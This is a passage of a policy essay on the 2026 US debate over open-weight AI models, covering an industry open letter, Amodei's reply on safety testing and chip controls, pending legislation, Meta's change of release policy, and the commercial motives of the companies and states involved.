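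The first published version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Palantir. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. But Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted on the first day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown.

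Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, widen access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and tests. They argue that customers who control their own models can avoid dependence on one provider, and that competition will spread the gains from AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models on safety grounds.

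The letter does not require signatories to publish their models, which helps to explain how OpenAI and Google could sign it. It is also vague about when a restriction would stop being premature, so a company could sign it and still think that some future model should never be public.

Amodei replied the following Monday. He wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

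He proposed three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and should act against companies that copy American models through industrial-scale distillation. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing before release, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He thought the testing would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

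Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample was a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccination campaign would take years.

The real disagreement between Amodei and the absolutists is over mandatory testing. A test has little point unless someone can stop a model that fails it. Suppose the testers fine-tune each open model to remove its refusals, as Seger and colleagues recommend, but test each closed model with its protections in place. Two equally capable models could then get different results, and at the highest levels of capability perhaps only closed models would pass. Critics could fairly call this a de facto ban on the strongest open models.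 Amodei could answer that the test had measured a real difference in what users could do with each model.

Both points are correct. A fair test may increase concentration, and a government that accepts the result should consider other ways to limit the power of the companies that pass. The Manhattan Institute suggests one. The leading laboratories want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on security, and the institute suggests that in exchange they should release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators have approved them. This would keep useful models available from more than one country, although the public would not get the most powerful ones.

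### Where the law stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general ban on publishing model weights or on using Chinese ones. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quoted a White House official as saying on 24 November that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models. The government was still considering tougher action against Chinese models at the time.

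The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would require the Commerce Department to look for barriers to the use of American open models and try to remove them. The department would also have to publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering matters such as censorship, data security and help with weapons. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored the bill, and a House subcommittee approved it on 1 September, as his office announced in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill then went to the full committee, and nobody appears to have reported a later vote. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

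Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two other proposals, which would restrict what the government itself may use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced in October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban a list of Chinese developers' models from the Pentagon, along with models that other companies derived from them.

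The second proposal could affect American companies. Uren reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot is on the Senate's list, so the Pentagon would presumably have to avoid Anysphere's model too. Officials might struggle to enforce such a rule against a supplier that didn't disclose which model it had built on, since modified weights are hard to trace.

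The government has also held back from punishing the Chinese laboratories directly. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration had delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that the administration had still not acted by mid-October. The Entity List restricts what American companies may export to a foreign organisation, so adding DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology. It would not by itself stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's weights.

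Rules on testing could matter more to publishers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House drew up a voluntary review of advanced models in August and planned to exempt cheaper open ones. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would allow the government to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the power to block models covered open weights, it would be the most direct American restriction on publication so far.

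The prospects of these bills are hard to judge because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Democratic representative is rewriting another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

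The only new rule in effect was the Commerce Department's November decision to restrict exports of advanced chips to five more countries and move against Chinese companies that rent such chips abroad, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. This is close to what Amodei wanted. The rule leaves weights free to circulate but could reduce the number of strong open models, because the companies that publish most of them would have less computing power for training.

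Private companies can have a similar effect without any new law. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that its new defences against distillation let others extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning. Amodei thinks distillation helps to keep Chinese models within a few months of American ones. If both claims are right, open models may fall further behind, leaving the leading closed companies with more exclusive control of AI.

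### Meta from Llama to Muse Glimmer

In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would keep a small number of companies from holding all the power. He also addressed fears of misuse, arguing that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could keep criminals in check because they could run the models on more computers.

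These two points conflict, because his defence against misuse works only if computing power stays concentrated, and Widder, West and Whittaker criticise that concentration.

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's interests. He resented the limits Apple had placed on what Meta could build for iPhones, and did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving Llama away. Outside developers might also improve it for free.

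A year later he cited new safety concerns and promised to be careful about what Meta published. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. Even so, it was one of the first 25 companies to sign the July letter. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites as an example of a model small enough to run on a personal device.

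Meta's policy in 2026 therefore looks more like OpenAI's than like its own policy of 2024. Both companies publish some smaller models and keep more ambitious ones closed. Safety may be part of the reason, but Zuckerberg's essay also suggests that giving a model away cost Meta little only as long as the company did not need the model itself to bring in money or keep it ahead of rivals. Meta would have published Muse Spark if it regarded open weights as a matter of principle.

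### Principles and commercial interests

Other companies' principles match their interests just as closely. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. If three companies controlled all advanced AI, they could bargain for lower prices or design their own chips, while thousands of businesses running open models would be less able to do either. The Straits Times makes the same point about demand. According to Zhou, Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes weights. Yet it keeps CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, proprietary, which would be hard to justify if it supported openness as a general principle.

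The closed laboratories benefit when governments worry about open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The article appeared two days before the July letter, which OpenAI signed within a week. OpenAI's view of the dangers probably didn't change in that time. It gave up little by signing, because it could still sell its closed models and had already published gpt-oss.

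Anthropic sells no open models, and two of Amodei's proposals, the limits on chips and on distillation, would slow its Chinese competitors. But he opposed the ban that would have helped his company most directly, and he was the only leader of a major American laboratory who refused to sign a popular letter. Both choices are some evidence that he believes what he says, though he risked very little by opposing a ban that many other companies were fighting.

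Publishing models brings Chinese laboratories commercial benefits as well as good publicity. Webster explains that DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed other start-ups how much attention an open model could attract from investors and engineers. American export controls also leave these companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users. Z.ai may sincerely want to help small security teams, but a company in its position would have reason to publish anyway.

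The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. They put Chinese technology into foreign companies' work, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercut the prices of American rivals. *GT Voice: Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the state-run Global Times, presents China's policy as inclusive and accuses the United States of using open source as a weapon. A November report from the US Congress, which Uren discusses, describes the same policy as a deliberate attempt to make other countries dependent on China. Both could be partly right, since giving a product away can be generous and still create dependence.

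Businesses that use open models appear to care least about ideology. When congressional investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere how they choose models, all three named performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

A company can profit from a policy and still be right about it. Nvidia would profit from open weights and Anthropic from testing, but open weights could still be the best protection against tyranny, and testing could still prevent a pandemic. Motives do help to predict what a publisher will do when its circumstances change, as Meta's did. China's policy could change too. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two, and that a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead it to restrict releases. Many of the people who now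 use open weights to avoid depending on a few American companies would then lose their main source of new models.
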